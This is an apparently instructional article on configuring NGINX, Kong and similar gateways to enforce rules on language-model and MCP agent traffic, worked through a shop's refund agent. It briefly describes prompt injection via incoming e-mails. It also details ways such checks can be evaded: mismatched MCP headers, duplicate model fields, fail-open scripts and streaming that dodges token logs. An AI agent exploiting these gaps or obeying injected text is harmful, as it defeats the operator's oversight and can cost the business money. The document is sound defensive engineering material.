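# API gateways such as Kong and NGINX as policy enforcement points for AI model traffic

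## What does an API gateway see when an application or an agent calls a model?

A reverse proxy is a server that receives requests on behalf of other servers. The client connects to the proxy as though it were the destination, and the proxy forwards the request to the real server over a second connection and returns the answer. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that one program accepts from others, here over HTTP. An API gateway is a reverse proxy with built-in functions for managing API traffic, such as authentication, rate limits, routing and logging. NGINX is a web server and reverse proxy, Kong is an API gateway built on NGINX, and Envoy is a proxy that many cloud systems run beside each of their services. Companies had such software in front of their own services long before they called any language model. Many now send their model traffic through it too,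 because a rule at the gateway applies to every application that connects through it.

A gateway that intercepts requests and carries out decisions to allow, change or refuse them is a policy enforcement point. A policy decision point evaluates the rules and returns those decisions. XACML, a standard for access rules from the industry body OASIS, uses both terms. TechTarget's *XACML (Extensible Access Control Markup Language)* dates the first version to February 2003, and the OASIS draft of version 4.0 still uses them. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, credits the concepts to XACML 2.0. It splits the decision point into an engine that decides and an administrator that orders the enforcement point to open or close the connection. The decision point can be as small as one line of the gateway's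 configuration, or it can be a separate service that the gateway queries before it forwards a request.

Rose and colleagues compare a policy enforcement point to an airport security checkpoint, which screens each passenger once. Everyone who passes has the same level of trust from there to the boarding gate. An API gateway likewise cannot apply rules beyond its place in the flow of traffic, so much of its control over AI model traffic depends on which messages pass through it and which parts of them it reads.

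### A support agent and its five rules

Take an online shop with a customer-support agent. An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and runs the tools that the model selects. This one reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced, by which agents discover and call tools on a server. The shop's MCP server offers three:

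- `lookup_order(order_id)` returns the details of an order.
- `issue_refund(order_id, amount)` pays money back, in whole dollars.
- `delete_customer(customer_id)` erases a customer's account.

The application can also place the text of incoming e-mails in the conversation. The shop wants its gateway to enforce five rules:

- Rule A: use only an approved model.
- Rule B: spend at most 200,000 tokens an hour.
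- Rule C: never call `delete_customer`.
- Rule D: refund at most $100.
- Rule E: issue no refund after reading an outside e-mail in the same task.

Rule E exists because anyone can write to the shop, and an e-mail may contain text meant to steer the model into paying out.

### One model call and its answer

A model call is an HTTP request to a model's API. Its body is JSON, a text format made of named fields. In the Chat Completions format, one of two that OpenAI offers, the support agent's request looks like this, with two of the three tool definitions left out:

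```
POST /v1/chat/completions
Authorization: Bearer <key of the support agent>

{
  "model": "gpt-5.6",
  "stream": false,
  "messages": [
    {"role": "system", "content": "You handle support for a web shop."},
    {"role": "user", "content": "Order 8841 arrived broken."}
  ],
  "tools": [{
    "type": "function",
    "function": {
      "name": "issue_refund",
      "description": "Pay back part or all of an order.",
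      "parameters": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "order_id": {"type": "string"},
          "amount": {"type": "integer"}
        },
        "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

Each message has a role, which marks where it comes from and how much weight the model should give it: the system message carries the operator's instructions, the user message the customer's words. The `tools` field describes the functions available to the model. Suppose the model settles on a refund. The answer then contains a tool call, which is a structured request, written by the model, that a named function be run with given arguments:

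```
{
  "choices": [{
    "message": {
      "role": "assistant",
      "content": null,
      "tool_calls": [{
        "id": "call_71",
        "type": "function",
        "function": {
          "name": "issue_refund",
          "arguments": "{\"order_id\":\"8841\",\"amount\":60}"
        }
      }]
    }
  }],
  "usage": {"prompt_tokens": 212, "completion_tokens": 24}
}
```

At this point no money has moved. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the application has to execute the function itself and return the result. An answer may contain no tool calls, one, or several, and each call's arguments arrive as a string containing JSON. To compare the amount with $100, software therefore has to parse the answer, find each tool call, and then parse its arguments.

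The format also varies between APIs. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, accepts tool calls only through the newer Responses API, which puts the conversation in `input` instead of `messages` and returns each tool call as an output item of type `function_call`. A gateway rule that looks for `tool_calls` will miss these calls and let the response through unless the rule's author planned for that case.

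### Tokens and streaming

The `usage` field counts tokens, the units of text that models read and write and that providers bill for. The provider's software converts text into a list of integers, each standing for an entry in the model's vocabulary, and converts the model's output back into text. Providers bill for more than the customer's own words. OpenAI inserts tool definitions into the system message and charges for them as input. Agents also tend to resend the whole conversation with every call, so a long e-mail that enters the conversation early counts as input again in each later call.

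A count of requests is therefore a poor substitute for rule B. *MCP Protocol & AI Gateways*, a guide from Apache APISIX, another open-source gateway project, says a single request can use anywhere from 100 to 100,000 tokens. The guide gives no measurements to support that range, but if it is roughly right, the shop's hourly allowance could cover anywhere from two requests to 2,000, depending on their size.

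With `"stream": true` the provider sends the answer in small pieces as the model produces it, usually as server-sent events, a format in which each piece is a line of text beginning with `data:`. Users like this because words appear at once. For a checkpoint it is awkward, since a tool call can arrive in fragments:

```
data: {"choices":[{"delta":{"tool_calls":[{"index":0,
  "function":{"arguments":"{\"order_id\":\"8841\",\"amo"}}]}}]}
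data: {"choices":[{"delta":{"tool_calls":[{"index":0,
  "function":{"arguments":"unt\":60}"}}]}}]}
```

(Line breaks inside each event were added to fit the page.) A filter that searches each fragment for the word "amount" fails here. To judge the refund, the gateway must hold the fragments until the call is complete, losing some of the speed of streaming.

### The agent loop, and where it crosses a network

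*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent queries the model. If the response contains a tool call, the agent runs it, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a plain message for the user. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. One pass through the loop for the support agent goes as follows.

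1. The agent requests the list of tools from the MCP server and copies their definitions into the model call. This crosses a network if the server runs on another machine.
2. The agent posts the model call to the provider. This crosses a network, and a gateway can stand in between. Codex, for one, lets its user configure the address to which it sends model calls, which is how an organisation points such an agent at a gateway.
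3. The provider returns the answer with the proposed tool call. It comes back through the same gateway, but a gateway that checks only requests passes it on unread.
4. The agent runs the tool. Whether this crosses a network depends on where the tool lives.
5. The agent adds the result to the conversation as a message with the role `tool` and posts the next model call. This crosses a network, with the result inside the body.

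Running the tool is the step with consequences, and it often happens without passing through a gateway. Codex gives the model a shell tool that starts processes on the user's computer. A sandbox restricts that tool, but Bolin notes that it does not cover tools from MCP servers, which must provide their own guardrails. In MCP's local mode, stdio, the agent's side launches the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output (Model Context Protocol, 2025), so there is no network traffic between them for a gateway to intercept. A gateway also cannot intercept the requests made by a provider's built-in web search tool, because they leave from the provider's machines.

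The remaining case is an MCP server over HTTP, and the support agent belongs here. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* requires the client to send every message as its own POST request to a single address. Shortened, the refund looks like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund
Authorization: Bearer <token of the support agent>
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

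{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "issue_refund",
            "arguments": {"order_id": "8841", "amount": 60}}}
```

So the shop can put a gateway in front of the model, where it can read what the model proposes, and in front of the MCP server, where it can read what the agent actually does. The same gateway may serve both places. A tool's name may differ between them. In Bolin's example, the tool `get-forecast` on a server called `weather` appears in the model call as `mcp__weather__get-forecast`, so a rule on the exact string `delete_customer` might match in front of the MCP server but not in front of the model.

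### What ordinary gateway rules read

Gateways developed alongside APIs in which the method and path show what a request does. In `DELETE /customers/42`, the method names the operation and the path names the object. Ordinary gateway rules check information outside the request body: the method, path, headers, and the identity that the gateway derives from an API key or token. This is enough to enforce a rule such as "the support role may not send DELETE to /customers".

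The URL and headers of a model call reveal little about it. The gateway receives `POST /v1/chat/completions` with the same key whether the agent uses an approved model or the most expensive one available, and whether the customer is asking about opening hours or the model is about to pay out $5,000. The model name, prompt, tool names and arguments are all in the body. Without reading the body, the gateway can still identify the support agent, reject unknown callers and limit the number of requests per minute. NGINX can also read bodies with a custom script, and Kong can with a plugin, but somebody has to set that up.

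MCP over HTTP had the same defect until the version of 28 July 2026. Earlier versions put all routing information in the JSON body, where rate limiters and web firewalls could not apply rules to it, according to the proposal for the change published by Model Context Protocol. Clients must now copy the method and the tool name into the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers shown above, which lets gateways "route and authorize on headers directly", according to the announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026). InfoQ's *MCP Goes Stateless* (2026) also reports that a gateway can route, throttle and meter agent traffic without opening the body.

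A client copies a tool argument into a header only if the MCP server has marked it for copying in the tool's definition and its value is an integer, a string or a true/false value. The shop could mark `amount` because it counts in whole dollars. If the shop had declared the field with JSON's `number` type to allow for cents, the mark would be invalid and conforming clients would drop the tool from their list.

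The proposal is also more cautious than the announcement about how useful the headers are. The client sets their values, so a faulty or malicious client could put `lookup_order` in the header and `delete_customer` in the body, and a gateway that checks only the header would let the request through. An MCP server on the new version must compare the two and refuse a mismatch, so a header rule depends on the server making that check. Older versions have no such check, so the specification advises gateways that enforce policy on these headers to reject requests with an old version number or none.

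The shop's five rules thus need facts from quite different places:

| Rule | Fact it needs | Where that fact travels |
|---|---|---|
| A, approved model | Model name | Body of the model call |
| B, 200,000 tokens an hour | Tokens used, summed over the hour | Body of each answer; the gateway must keep the sum |
| C, no `delete_customer` | Tool name | Body of the model's answer; body of the MCP call and, since July 2026, its header |
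| D, at most $100 | The `amount` argument | String inside the model's answer; body of the MCP call, and a header if the server marks it |
| E, no refund after an outside e-mail | What the agent read earlier in the task | Conversation history in the model call; absent from the MCP call |

Rule E differs from the other rules because it depends on what the agent has already read. The MCP request for a refund is identical whether or not the agent has just read a stranger's e-mail, and the tools page of Model Context Protocol states that the current protocol has no session linking one tool call to the next. The model call includes the history if the agent resends it, but no standard field labels a message as an outside e-mail. Sometimes the gateway can't see the full history. The Responses API lets an application send only the new items and a reference to the previous answer, and an agent can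 replace a long conversation with a compacted version, part of which is encrypted so that only the provider can read it.

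## How can NGINX enforce rules on model calls?

NGINX takes its rules from a configuration file made of directives, short commands that an operator groups into blocks. The `location` block, the most important one here, applies its directives to requests for a given path. The long-standing directives for controlling access work on the parts of a request outside the body. To read the body, an operator writes a script in njs, NGINX's JavaScript module, and calls it from the configuration.

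### The built-in directives

Without any script, a configuration for the shop's support agent could look like this, minus the certificate settings:

```
map $http_authorization $client_name {
    default                              "";
    "Bearer <key of the support agent>"  "support-agent";
}
limit_req_zone $client_name zone=per_client:1m rate=60r/m;

server {
    listen 443 ssl;

    location = /v1/chat/completions {
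        if ($client_name = "") { return 401; }
        client_max_body_size 1m;
        limit_req zone=per_client burst=10;
        limit_req_status 429;

        proxy_pass https://api.openai.com;
        proxy_pass_request_headers off;
        proxy_set_header Authorization "Bearer <OpenAI key>";
        proxy_set_header Content-Type "application/json";
    }

    location / { return 404; }
}
```

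The equals sign after `location` requires an exact match, and NGINX returns a 404 for every other path. Crilly (2021) ends his example API with the same kind of catch-all in *Deploying NGINX as an API Gateway, Part 2*. A short list of open paths is valuable for model traffic because the support agent can reach only Chat Completions at the provider. If the shop moves to GPT-6 Astra, it has to open the Responses API path and write rules for that format.

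Crilly also restricts HTTP methods so that ordinary clients can read a price with GET but only administrators can change it with PATCH. This doesn't help with model calls, which all use POST. His allowlist is more useful for them. A `map` block maps each API key to a name or a yes/no value, and NGINX rejects callers not listed in the map.

By default, NGINX limits request bodies to 1 MB and rejects larger ones with status 413. Crilly lowers the limit to 16 KB for a pricing service. That setting would cut off an agent after a few turns, because the agent resends its conversation with every call. By the common rule of thumb of about four English characters per token, the 1 MB default allows about 260,000 tokens, so one request could exceed the hourly allowance in rule B. The limit guards against enormous prompts but doesn't affect the length of the answer.

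The second `Authorization` line matters more than any of these limits because every other rule depends on the agent's calls going through the gateway. The line replaces the agent's key with the shop's OpenAI key, which the agent never holds, so the agent cannot skip the gateway and call OpenAI directly. If the agent's own key leaks, the shop changes one line of the map and its other applications keep working.

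### Why a request limit is not a budget

Crilly recommends rate limits because a buggy client can enter a loop and overwhelm the service behind the gateway. Agents do get stuck in loops, so a limit of 60 requests a minute is worth having. It is also easy to set the wrong limit. Crilly's text describes ten requests a second, but his code allows one request a second. By default, NGINX rejects excess requests with status 503. Crilly changes this to 429, "Too Many Requests", to signal that the client should slow down.

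As a limit on cost it fails, because the price of a request depends on its tokens:

| Tokens per request | Tokens per minute at 60 requests | Tokens per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12,000 | 720,000 |
| 100,000 | 6,000,000 | 360,000,000 |

The two rows differ by a factor of 500 under the same limit, and both break rule B. A limit strict enough for the largest requests would allow two an hour, but the agent needs at least two model calls to look up one order and report back to the customer.

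### The authorisation subrequest

A company with hundreds of applications will not want to keep their keys in a `map`. It can instead use the `auth_request` directive, which makes NGINX send an internal subrequest to a separate service, at an address the operator chooses, before forwarding each request. According to NGINX's *Authentication Based on Subrequest Result*, NGINX allows the original request if the subrequest returns a status between 200 and 299, and refuses it if the status is 401 or 403. The service is then the policy decision point, and NGINX is the policy enforcement point.

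The authorisation service has to decide without the request body, because NGINX discards it for authorisation subrequests. Operators following NGINX's guide turn off body forwarding, blank the `Content-Length` header and pass the original address in an extra header. According to a comment in NGINX's test suite, NGINX always gives the subrequest a fake body to protect the real one, which may be stored in a file. Otherwise, if NGINX tried one server and then a fallback with its own authorisation check, the check would run through the same proxy code and close the file, and the fallback server would receive a request with no body.

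`auth_request` can check who is calling and whether that caller may use models at all. It cannot enforce rule A, because the model's name is in the request body, which NGINX does not send to the authorization service.

NGINX handles identity checks well. In a guide to OAuth 2.0, the common standard for access tokens (credentials, unrelated to the tokens that models read), NGINX combines `auth_request` with a short njs function. The function sends the caller's token to the identity provider that issued it. The provider returns status 200 whether or not the token is valid and reports validity in a JSON field called `active`, so the function returns 204 for a valid token, 403 for an invalid one, and 401 for an error. It can also return attributes such as the username for use in later rules. To avoid contacting the provider on every request, NGINX suggests caching each result for 10 seconds,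 so a token revoked during that time may still work until the cached result expires.

### What buffering does to streaming

By default, NGINX collects a provider's answer in memory buffers and passes it on as they fill. This suits web pages, but a streamed answer consists of small events, so much of the text can sit in a buffer and then reach the customer all at once. The directive `proxy_buffering off` makes NGINX pass on each piece as it arrives.

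Turning buffering off makes answers harder to check. The njs directive `js_body_filter` can run a function on an answer, but NGINX's *Module ngx_http_js_module* specifies that NGINX calls the function once for each chunk of data and that the function must return immediately. It therefore cannot wait for a decision from an outside service. If a rule depends on a complete tool call, the script has to hold the earlier chunks itself. By then NGINX has already sent the status line, so the script can alter or withhold the rest of the answer but cannot return a 403.

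### NGINX's demonstration of an AI proxy

NGINX has published a worked example, with code, of a proxy in front of OpenAI and Anthropic. Clients write to it in the Chat Completions format, and an njs function called `route` handles each request:

1. It takes the caller's name from a header, `X-User`. A missing name gets status 401 and an unknown one 403.
2. It parses the body and reads the `model` field. Malformed JSON or a missing model gets 400.
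3. It looks up the caller in a file, `rbac.json`, that lists the models each user may call. A model that is not on the caller's list gets 404.
4. It sends a subrequest to an internal location, which outside clients cannot reach. There NGINX adds the provider's key and forwards the call.
5. If the provider returns any status other than 200 and the file names a backup model for this user, it tries the backup.
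6. It converts an Anthropic answer into OpenAI's format and copies the token counts into NGINX's access log. The sample entry for a successful request shows 13 prompt tokens and 39 completion tokens.

Rule A then needs only a few lines in `rbac.json`:

```
{
  "users": {
    "support-agent": {"models": [{"name": "gpt-5.6"}]}
  },
  "models": {
    "gpt-5.6": {"provider": "openai", "location": "/openai"}
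  }
}
```

A call that names `gpt-5.6` goes through, and a call that names anything else gets a 404. The script reads `rbac.json` on every request, so changes to the file, including mistakes, take effect without a restart. One version of the file in NGINX's post has a stray comma that makes it invalid JSON. With that version, the code would answer every request with status 500, which blocks permitted calls but also keeps anyone from reaching a forbidden model.

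The backup model needs more care because the code checks the requested model against the caller's list, but not the backup. An administrator who names an unapproved model as the backup has in effect approved it. The code also switches to the backup after any failure, even when the first provider rejected the request as malformed, and each switch sends the customer's conversation to a second company.

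### Where the demonstration falls short

NGINX offers the code as a proof of concept, without guarantees. The main limits listed in the README are that it has no real authentication, streaming or rate limiting, and that it translates only part of each provider's format. Authentication and rate limiting are easy to add. Any program that can reach the proxy can send the header `X-User: support-agent` and receive that agent's permissions, so the shop should take the name from a key or an access token instead. It can add `auth_request` for authentication and `limit_req` for rate limiting to the same `location` block without changing the JavaScript, since both run before the script.

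Streaming is harder because the function waits for the provider's whole answer before it returns anything. The code still accepts requests with `"stream": true`. On the OpenAI route, the client would receive all the provider's events together at the end. The logging step can parse only a single JSON object, so it would write a warning instead of the token counts. A client could therefore keep its usage out of the token log by setting that one field. On the Anthropic route, the same parsing failure occurs in the translation step, and the client gets a 500 error.

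The translation is the most serious problem for an agent. To convert a request for Anthropic, the code builds a new object and copies the model, the messages and a few settings into it, but not `tools`. The model receives the customer's complaint without the definition of `issue_refund`, so it can only reply in text. The agent's loop treats a plain message as the end of the task. The customer may get an apology, or even the promise of a refund that nobody issues, while the access log shows status 200 and a normal token count.

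The code copies only the text of each part of Anthropic's answer, so any tool call would be lost even if the request had included the tools. It also passes on past tool results under OpenAI's role `tool`, which Anthropic's format does not have, so switching to Anthropic in the middle of a task would probably produce an error.

The code also limits the answer to 512 tokens if the client sets no limit. If the client asks for a temperature of 0, the setting for the least random output, the code changes it to 1.0 because it treats zero as a missing value.

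This matters most at failover. A shop could test its agent against OpenAI for months and see every tool work, then lose all the tools when an outage switches it to another provider. An agent without tools is harmless under rules C, D and E, but it cannot do its job, and the log would not show why. An agent on this proxy should stay with one provider unless the shop completes the translation itself.

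NGINX also says the proxy's major limitation is that it has no AI security guardrails, such as checks for prompt injection, and that njs cannot implement them. (F5, which owns NGINX, sells a separate AI Gateway product.) The claim is fair about running a detector inside njs, but it overstates the limit on enforcement, since an njs function can send a prompt to an outside detector and refuse the request if the detector flags it.

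### Checking the body before NGINX forwards the request

The demonstration's function handles the whole exchange, which causes most of the trouble with streaming and translation. For rule A alone, the shop would rather inspect the body, approve or refuse the request, and leave the rest to ordinary proxying. For a long time this required a workaround, because NGINX normally streams a body to the server behind it without making a copy for scripts. In Crilly's 2021 example, the operator adds a `mirror` directive, which forces NGINX to read the body early by duplicating the request to a dead-end address. A script then parses the body and returns the name of the real server if the JSON is valid, or of a local server that always answers with an error if it isn't.

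Long prompts could also cause errors. Before njs 0.8.10, released in April 2025 (NGINX, 2025), a script got an exception if it tried to read a request body larger than the memory buffer. With an older version, the demonstration would reject a long conversation as "Invalid JSON".

Since May 2026 njs has had a direct way. NGINX's *Changes* (2026) lists two additions in version 0.9.9: the directive `js_access`, which runs a function before NGINX forwards the request, and methods such as `readRequestJSON()` that read the body inside it. A sketch of rule A now looks like this:

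```
async function check_model(r) {
    try {
        const body = await r.readRequestJSON();
        if (r.variables.client_name === "support-agent"
                && body.model === "gpt-5.6") {
            return;                  // lets the request through
        }
    } catch (e) {
        r.error("model check failed: " + e.message);
    }
    r.return(403);                   // refuses everything else
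}

export default {check_model};
```

After importing the file, the shop adds `js_access policy.check_model;` to the `location` block. NGINX still forwards approved requests with `proxy_pass`, so streaming works and the `tools` field stays in place. The function could read any other field of the request in the same way. It can also wait for an outside service, as `auth_request` does, when a rule depends on the request body.

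The sketch ends with a refusal because a `js_access` function that finishes without refusing grants access, so a branch that the programmer forgot would let the request in. Only one path in the sketch grants access, and an error leads to the refusal at the bottom. Security engineers say that a gateway fails closed when it refuses a request because it cannot complete a check, and fails open when it lets the request through. AWS's *CVE-2026-18329* (2026) describes a fail-open flaw in the njs module, made public on 2 September, in which an exception during such a check could let a request proceed.

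The shop should also leave the `satisfy` directive at its default, which requires a request to pass every access check. With `satisfy any`, a request with a valid key would get through even if it were for an unapproved model.

The older demonstration is stricter in one respect, because it parses the body and writes it out again, so the provider receives exactly what the script checked. With `js_access`, the provider receives the client's original text. If that text contains two `model` fields, JavaScript keeps the last, and a provider whose software keeps the first would run a model that the script never checked. A careful script would reject bodies with duplicate `model` fields.

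A JavaScript policy is as powerful as the NGINX configuration file, and NGINX treats the two as equally trusted. Anyone who can edit the script can change the rules, so an organization should review changes to `policy.js` as closely as changes to `nginx.conf`.

### What rule B needs in addition

The demonstration writes token counts to a log, from which the shop can work out after the fact that the agent overspent. To stop the agent at 200,000 tokens, NGINX needs a running total that it checks before each call and increases after each answer. njs can keep one in a shared dictionary, an area of memory that all of NGINX's worker processes can read and write. The operator declares it with `js_shared_dict_zone zone=spend:1M type=number timeout=2h;` and adds a few lines to the demonstration's function:

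```
// before the call to the provider
const key = user + ":" + new Date().toISOString().slice(0, 13);
if ((ngx.shared.spend.get(key) || 0) >= 200000) {
    r.return(429);
    return;
}

// after the answer, with its usage field in hand
ngx.shared.spend.incr(key, usage.total_tokens, 0);
```

The key contains the date and the hour, as in `support-agent:2026-10-07T14`, so a new count begins every hour even if the old entry hasn't expired. This is a sensible precaution because NGINX's *Releases* records that, before version 0.9.7, increasing a counter replaced its expiry time with the dictionary's default. A script that relied on a one-hour expiry could have reset the budget too early or too late.

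The limit is still approximate, because NGINX gets a call's token count only after the provider has answered. If the total is 199,000 tokens and the agent sends ten calls at once, all ten pass the check. At 20,000 tokens each, they bring the total to 399,000. A stricter version would reserve an estimated number of tokens before each call and correct it afterwards.

The dictionary is held in memory, so a restart resets the count to zero unless the operator has named a file to save it in. Before version 0.9.6, a bug made entries restored from that file look expired. Each NGINX machine also keeps its own dictionary, so an organization with two gateways would allow up to twice the budget.

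Streaming adds more work. In the Chat Completions format, a streamed answer includes its token count only if the request includes an option for it, and the count arrives near the end. The script would have to add that option to each request and find the count among the chunks. A competent programmer could do all this, but the shop would be writing and maintaining its own accounting system, whereas Kong offers token limits as a plugin.

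### Monitoring MCP traffic

Everything so far concerns traffic from the agent to the model. For traffic from the agent to its tools, NGINX released an open-source module called Agentic Observability in 2026. The module, also an njs script, reads MCP messages as they pass and extracts the tool's name, any error, and the identities of the client and the server. NGINX exports these details through OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring data, and the reference setup stores them in a database and displays them on dashboards.

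These dashboards show operators which tools are slow, which servers fail often and which agents send the most traffic. One reason the script has to read the messages is that an MCP server can report a failed tool call inside a response that looks successful at the HTTP level, which NGINX's ordinary statistics would count as a success. The dashboards can also break traffic down by session, but this view will probably not stay useful for long, since the July 2026 version of MCP no longer has sessions that link one call to the next.

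The module monitors calls but does not block them. If the support agent calls `delete_customer`, the call appears on a dashboard only after the account has been deleted. NGINX suggests that the figures may show that certain clients need to be blocked or rate-limited, but the operator has to write those rules separately. NGINX said in the announcement that it planned to add features for "routing and other policy decisions" on agent traffic later in 2026.

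The module is most useful to the shop before the shop writes rule C. From a few weeks of records, the shop could learn which tools the agent calls, under what names, and whether banning `delete_customer` would interrupt legitimate work.

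## How can Kong enforce rules on model calls?

In Kong, plugins do most of what requires scripting in NGINX. A plugin is a module that Kong runs on a request or response. An operator can attach one to a route (a path that Kong accepts), a consumer (Kong's term for a known caller) or all traffic. Much of the work is choosing plugins, configuring them and knowing the order in which they run.

### The plugin chain

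Each type of plugin has a priority number, and Kong runs the highest number first. These numbers come from Kong's *AI Policies*, which uses the newer name "policy" for a plugin:

| Plugin | Priority | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-Function | 1,000,000 | Runs the operator's own code, written in the language Lua |
| ACL (access control list) | 950 | Allows or denies callers |
| Rate Limiting | 910 | Counts requests |
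| AI Rate Limiting Advanced | 905 | Counts tokens or cost |
| AI Lakera Guard | 784 | Sends text to an outside classifier |
| AI RAG Injector | 778 | Adds passages from a company's documents to the prompt |
| AI Semantic Prompt Guard | 775 | Compares prompts with listed topics |
| AI Prompt Decorator | 772 | Adds fixed messages to the conversation |
| AI Prompt Guard | 771 | Searches prompts for text patterns |
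| AI Semantic Cache | 765 | Reuses an earlier answer to a similar prompt |

The plugin order mostly suits model traffic. Kong rejects over-budget callers before spending time and money on an outside classifier, and prompts that a filter rejects never reach the model. But the filters don't all check the same version of the prompt. Judging by the plugins' priority numbers, Lakera checks a request before the RAG injector adds the company's documents, and AI Prompt Guard checks it afterwards. In version 2.3.0, the guards run after the decorator and template plugins so that they inspect the prompt the provider receives, according to a changelog entry dated 4 November 2026 (Kong, 2026). The entry does not mention the RAG injector.

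### Turning a route into a model endpoint

The AI Proxy plugin serves the same purpose as NGINX's demonstration script. According to Kong, it accepts a request in OpenAI's format, translates it for the configured provider, finds the provider's address and adds the provider's key. It then translates the response back and records token usage for Kong's logging plugins. It also supports streaming and function calling, which the NGINX demonstration lacked.

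With rules A and B, a configuration for the support agent could look like this:

```
_format_version: "3.0"
consumers:
  - username: support-agent
    keyauth_credentials:
      - key: <key of the support agent>
services:
  - name: openai
    url: http://localhost:32000    # AI Proxy supplies the real address
    routes:
      - name: support-chat
        paths: ["/v1/chat/completions"]
        plugins:
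          - name: key-auth
          - name: ai-proxy
            config:
              model:
                provider: openai
                name: gpt-5.6
              route_type: llm/v1/chat
              auth:
                header_value: Bearer <OpenAI key>
                header_name: Authorization
          - name: ai-rate-limiting-advanced
            config:
              identifier: consumer
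              llm_providers:
                - name: openai
                  limit: [200000]
                  window_size: [3600]
```

Rule A needs no code because AI Proxy returns a 400 error if a request specifies any model other than `gpt-5.6`. The last block sets rule B, which limits each consumer to 200,000 tokens in 3,600 seconds. The `key-auth` plugin accepts any consumer with a valid key, so a company with several applications would add the ACL plugin to keep the other applications off this route.

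Two settings can undo these rules. In AI Proxy, an operator can set the model name to a placeholder such as `$(headers.x-model)`, which is filled in from a request header. This helps when one route serves many models, but it lets the client choose the model unless another rule checks the header. The other setting, `auth.allow_override`, lets a client replace the shop's provider key with its own, so the client spends on an account that the shop may not control.

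Translation is still a weak point, though a much smaller one than in the NGINX demonstration. Version 2.3.0 fixes a bug in the conversion for Anthropic's format that dropped parallel tool calls, so an agent that asked for two order lookups might have received only one. A shop that uses a single provider can avoid such bugs by setting `llm_format` to that provider's format. AI Proxy then passes requests on without conversion and still records usage and cost.

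### What needs a licence

The open-source edition of Kong includes AI Proxy and AI Prompt Guard, so a shop can enforce rule A without paying. Rule B requires an Enterprise licence or custom code. Kong's *AI Gateway Features June 2024* (2024) labels token-based rate limiting and a filter that uses Microsoft's Azure Content Safety as Enterprise features. The Lakera plugin also requires an Enterprise licence, as does the self-hosted version of Kong's tutorial for AI Semantic Prompt Guard. A shop on the free edition would have to write its own Lua code to count tokens, just as it would have to write its own code with njs.

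### Token limits and how far they overshoot

The token count arrives with the answer, so Kong's limit, like the njs counter, can stop only later calls. If *n* calls of *t* tokens each run at the same time, the total can exceed the limit by almost *n* × *t* tokens.

Kong reduces this with what it calls a pre-charge, which reserves part of the quota while a call is in flight. The estimate seems to come from the text of the prompt, because Kong notes that removing a blank line from that text lowers the pre-charge by one token per request. If so, it does not cover the answer. Suppose each of ten calls has 15,000 tokens of prompt and 5,000 of answer, and the gateway admits a call whenever the count, including reservations, is below 200,000:

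| Tokens already used | Total after ten calls, no reservation | Calls admitted with reservation | Total with reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 | 10 | 200,000 |
| 100,000 | 300,000 | 7 | 240,000 |
| 199,000 | 399,000 | 1 | 219,000 |

In the middle row, the seventh call gets through because the count is 190,000 when it arrives. Reservation makes the overshoot tolerable but doesn't remove it. Capping the length of answers would shrink it further, because the reservation doesn't cover answers.

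The kind of time window also affects how many tokens an agent can use in an hour. *Token Rate Limit & Quota*, from the documentation for Traefik, a rival gateway, describes two kinds. In a token bucket, the allowance refills at a steady rate, which for rule B would be about 3,333 tokens a minute. An agent that starts with a full bucket can use 200,000 tokens at once and nearly 200,000 more during the hour as the bucket refills. A sliding window matches rule B better because it counts the tokens an agent used in the past 60 minutes. The njs counter in the last section used a third kind, a fixed clock hour, which would allow 200,000 tokens at 14:59 and another 200,000 at 15:00.

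A limit also depends on the gateway finding the token count in the answer. In Traefik, the operator can specify where the count is, but if nothing is there, Traefik counts the call as zero tokens and the budget would never run out. This could easily happen to the shop when it moves to GPT-6 Astra, because Chat Completions calls the input count `prompt_tokens` and the Responses API calls it `input_tokens`. Traefik has built-in settings for both formats, but the operator has to pick the right one. Traefik also holds back a streamed answer until the count arrives at the end, so the customer gets the whole text at once.

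Until version 2.3.0, Kong overcounted costs by charging an application again for a stored answer's tokens when it read the answer back from the Responses API. Kong can also limit cost instead of tokens, but tokens are safer for a hard ceiling because Kong prices any model missing from its list at zero, logging only a warning.

### The regular-expression guard

None of the shop's five rules concerns what customers may talk about, but many organisations want such a rule, and Kong offers several filters for it. AI Prompt Guard, the simplest, works with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. Kong describes how it decides:

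1. If the prompt matches a pattern on the deny list, the caller gets a 400 error.
2. If there is an allow list and the prompt matches nothing on it, the caller also gets a 400 error.
3. Otherwise the request goes through.

Deny patterns therefore take precedence over allow patterns. Kong also recommends deny patterns for invisible Unicode characters, which people don't see on screen but a model still processes.

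Kong's *Use AI Prompt Guard plugin to govern your LLM traffic* sets up such a guard for an IT helpdesk. The six allow patterns include "what is", "how do i" and "install". The ten deny patterns include "hack", "phish" and "dating". Working through a few ordinary messages by hand shows how roughly this sorts them:

| Message | What it matches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How do I stop Windows updating overnight? | Allow: "how do i". Deny: "dating", inside "updating" | Refused |
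| My laptop won't start. | Nothing | Refused |
| What is the easiest way to read my manager's e-mail? | Allow: "what is" | Passed |

The first mistake is easy to fix by making the pattern match only whole words. The other two are harder to fix because they come from the method itself. An allow list can't include every way people phrase a complaint, and a bad request may not contain any blocked words. Regular expressions suit text with a fixed format, such as card numbers, API keys and those invisible characters.

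By default, the guard scans every message whose role is `user`, including old ones that an agent resends. A refused message that stays in the history will therefore block every later call in that conversation. An option limits the scan to the last user message, but before Kong Gateway 3.8 a bug in this option made the guard check the first user message instead, according to Kong's *Changelog*.

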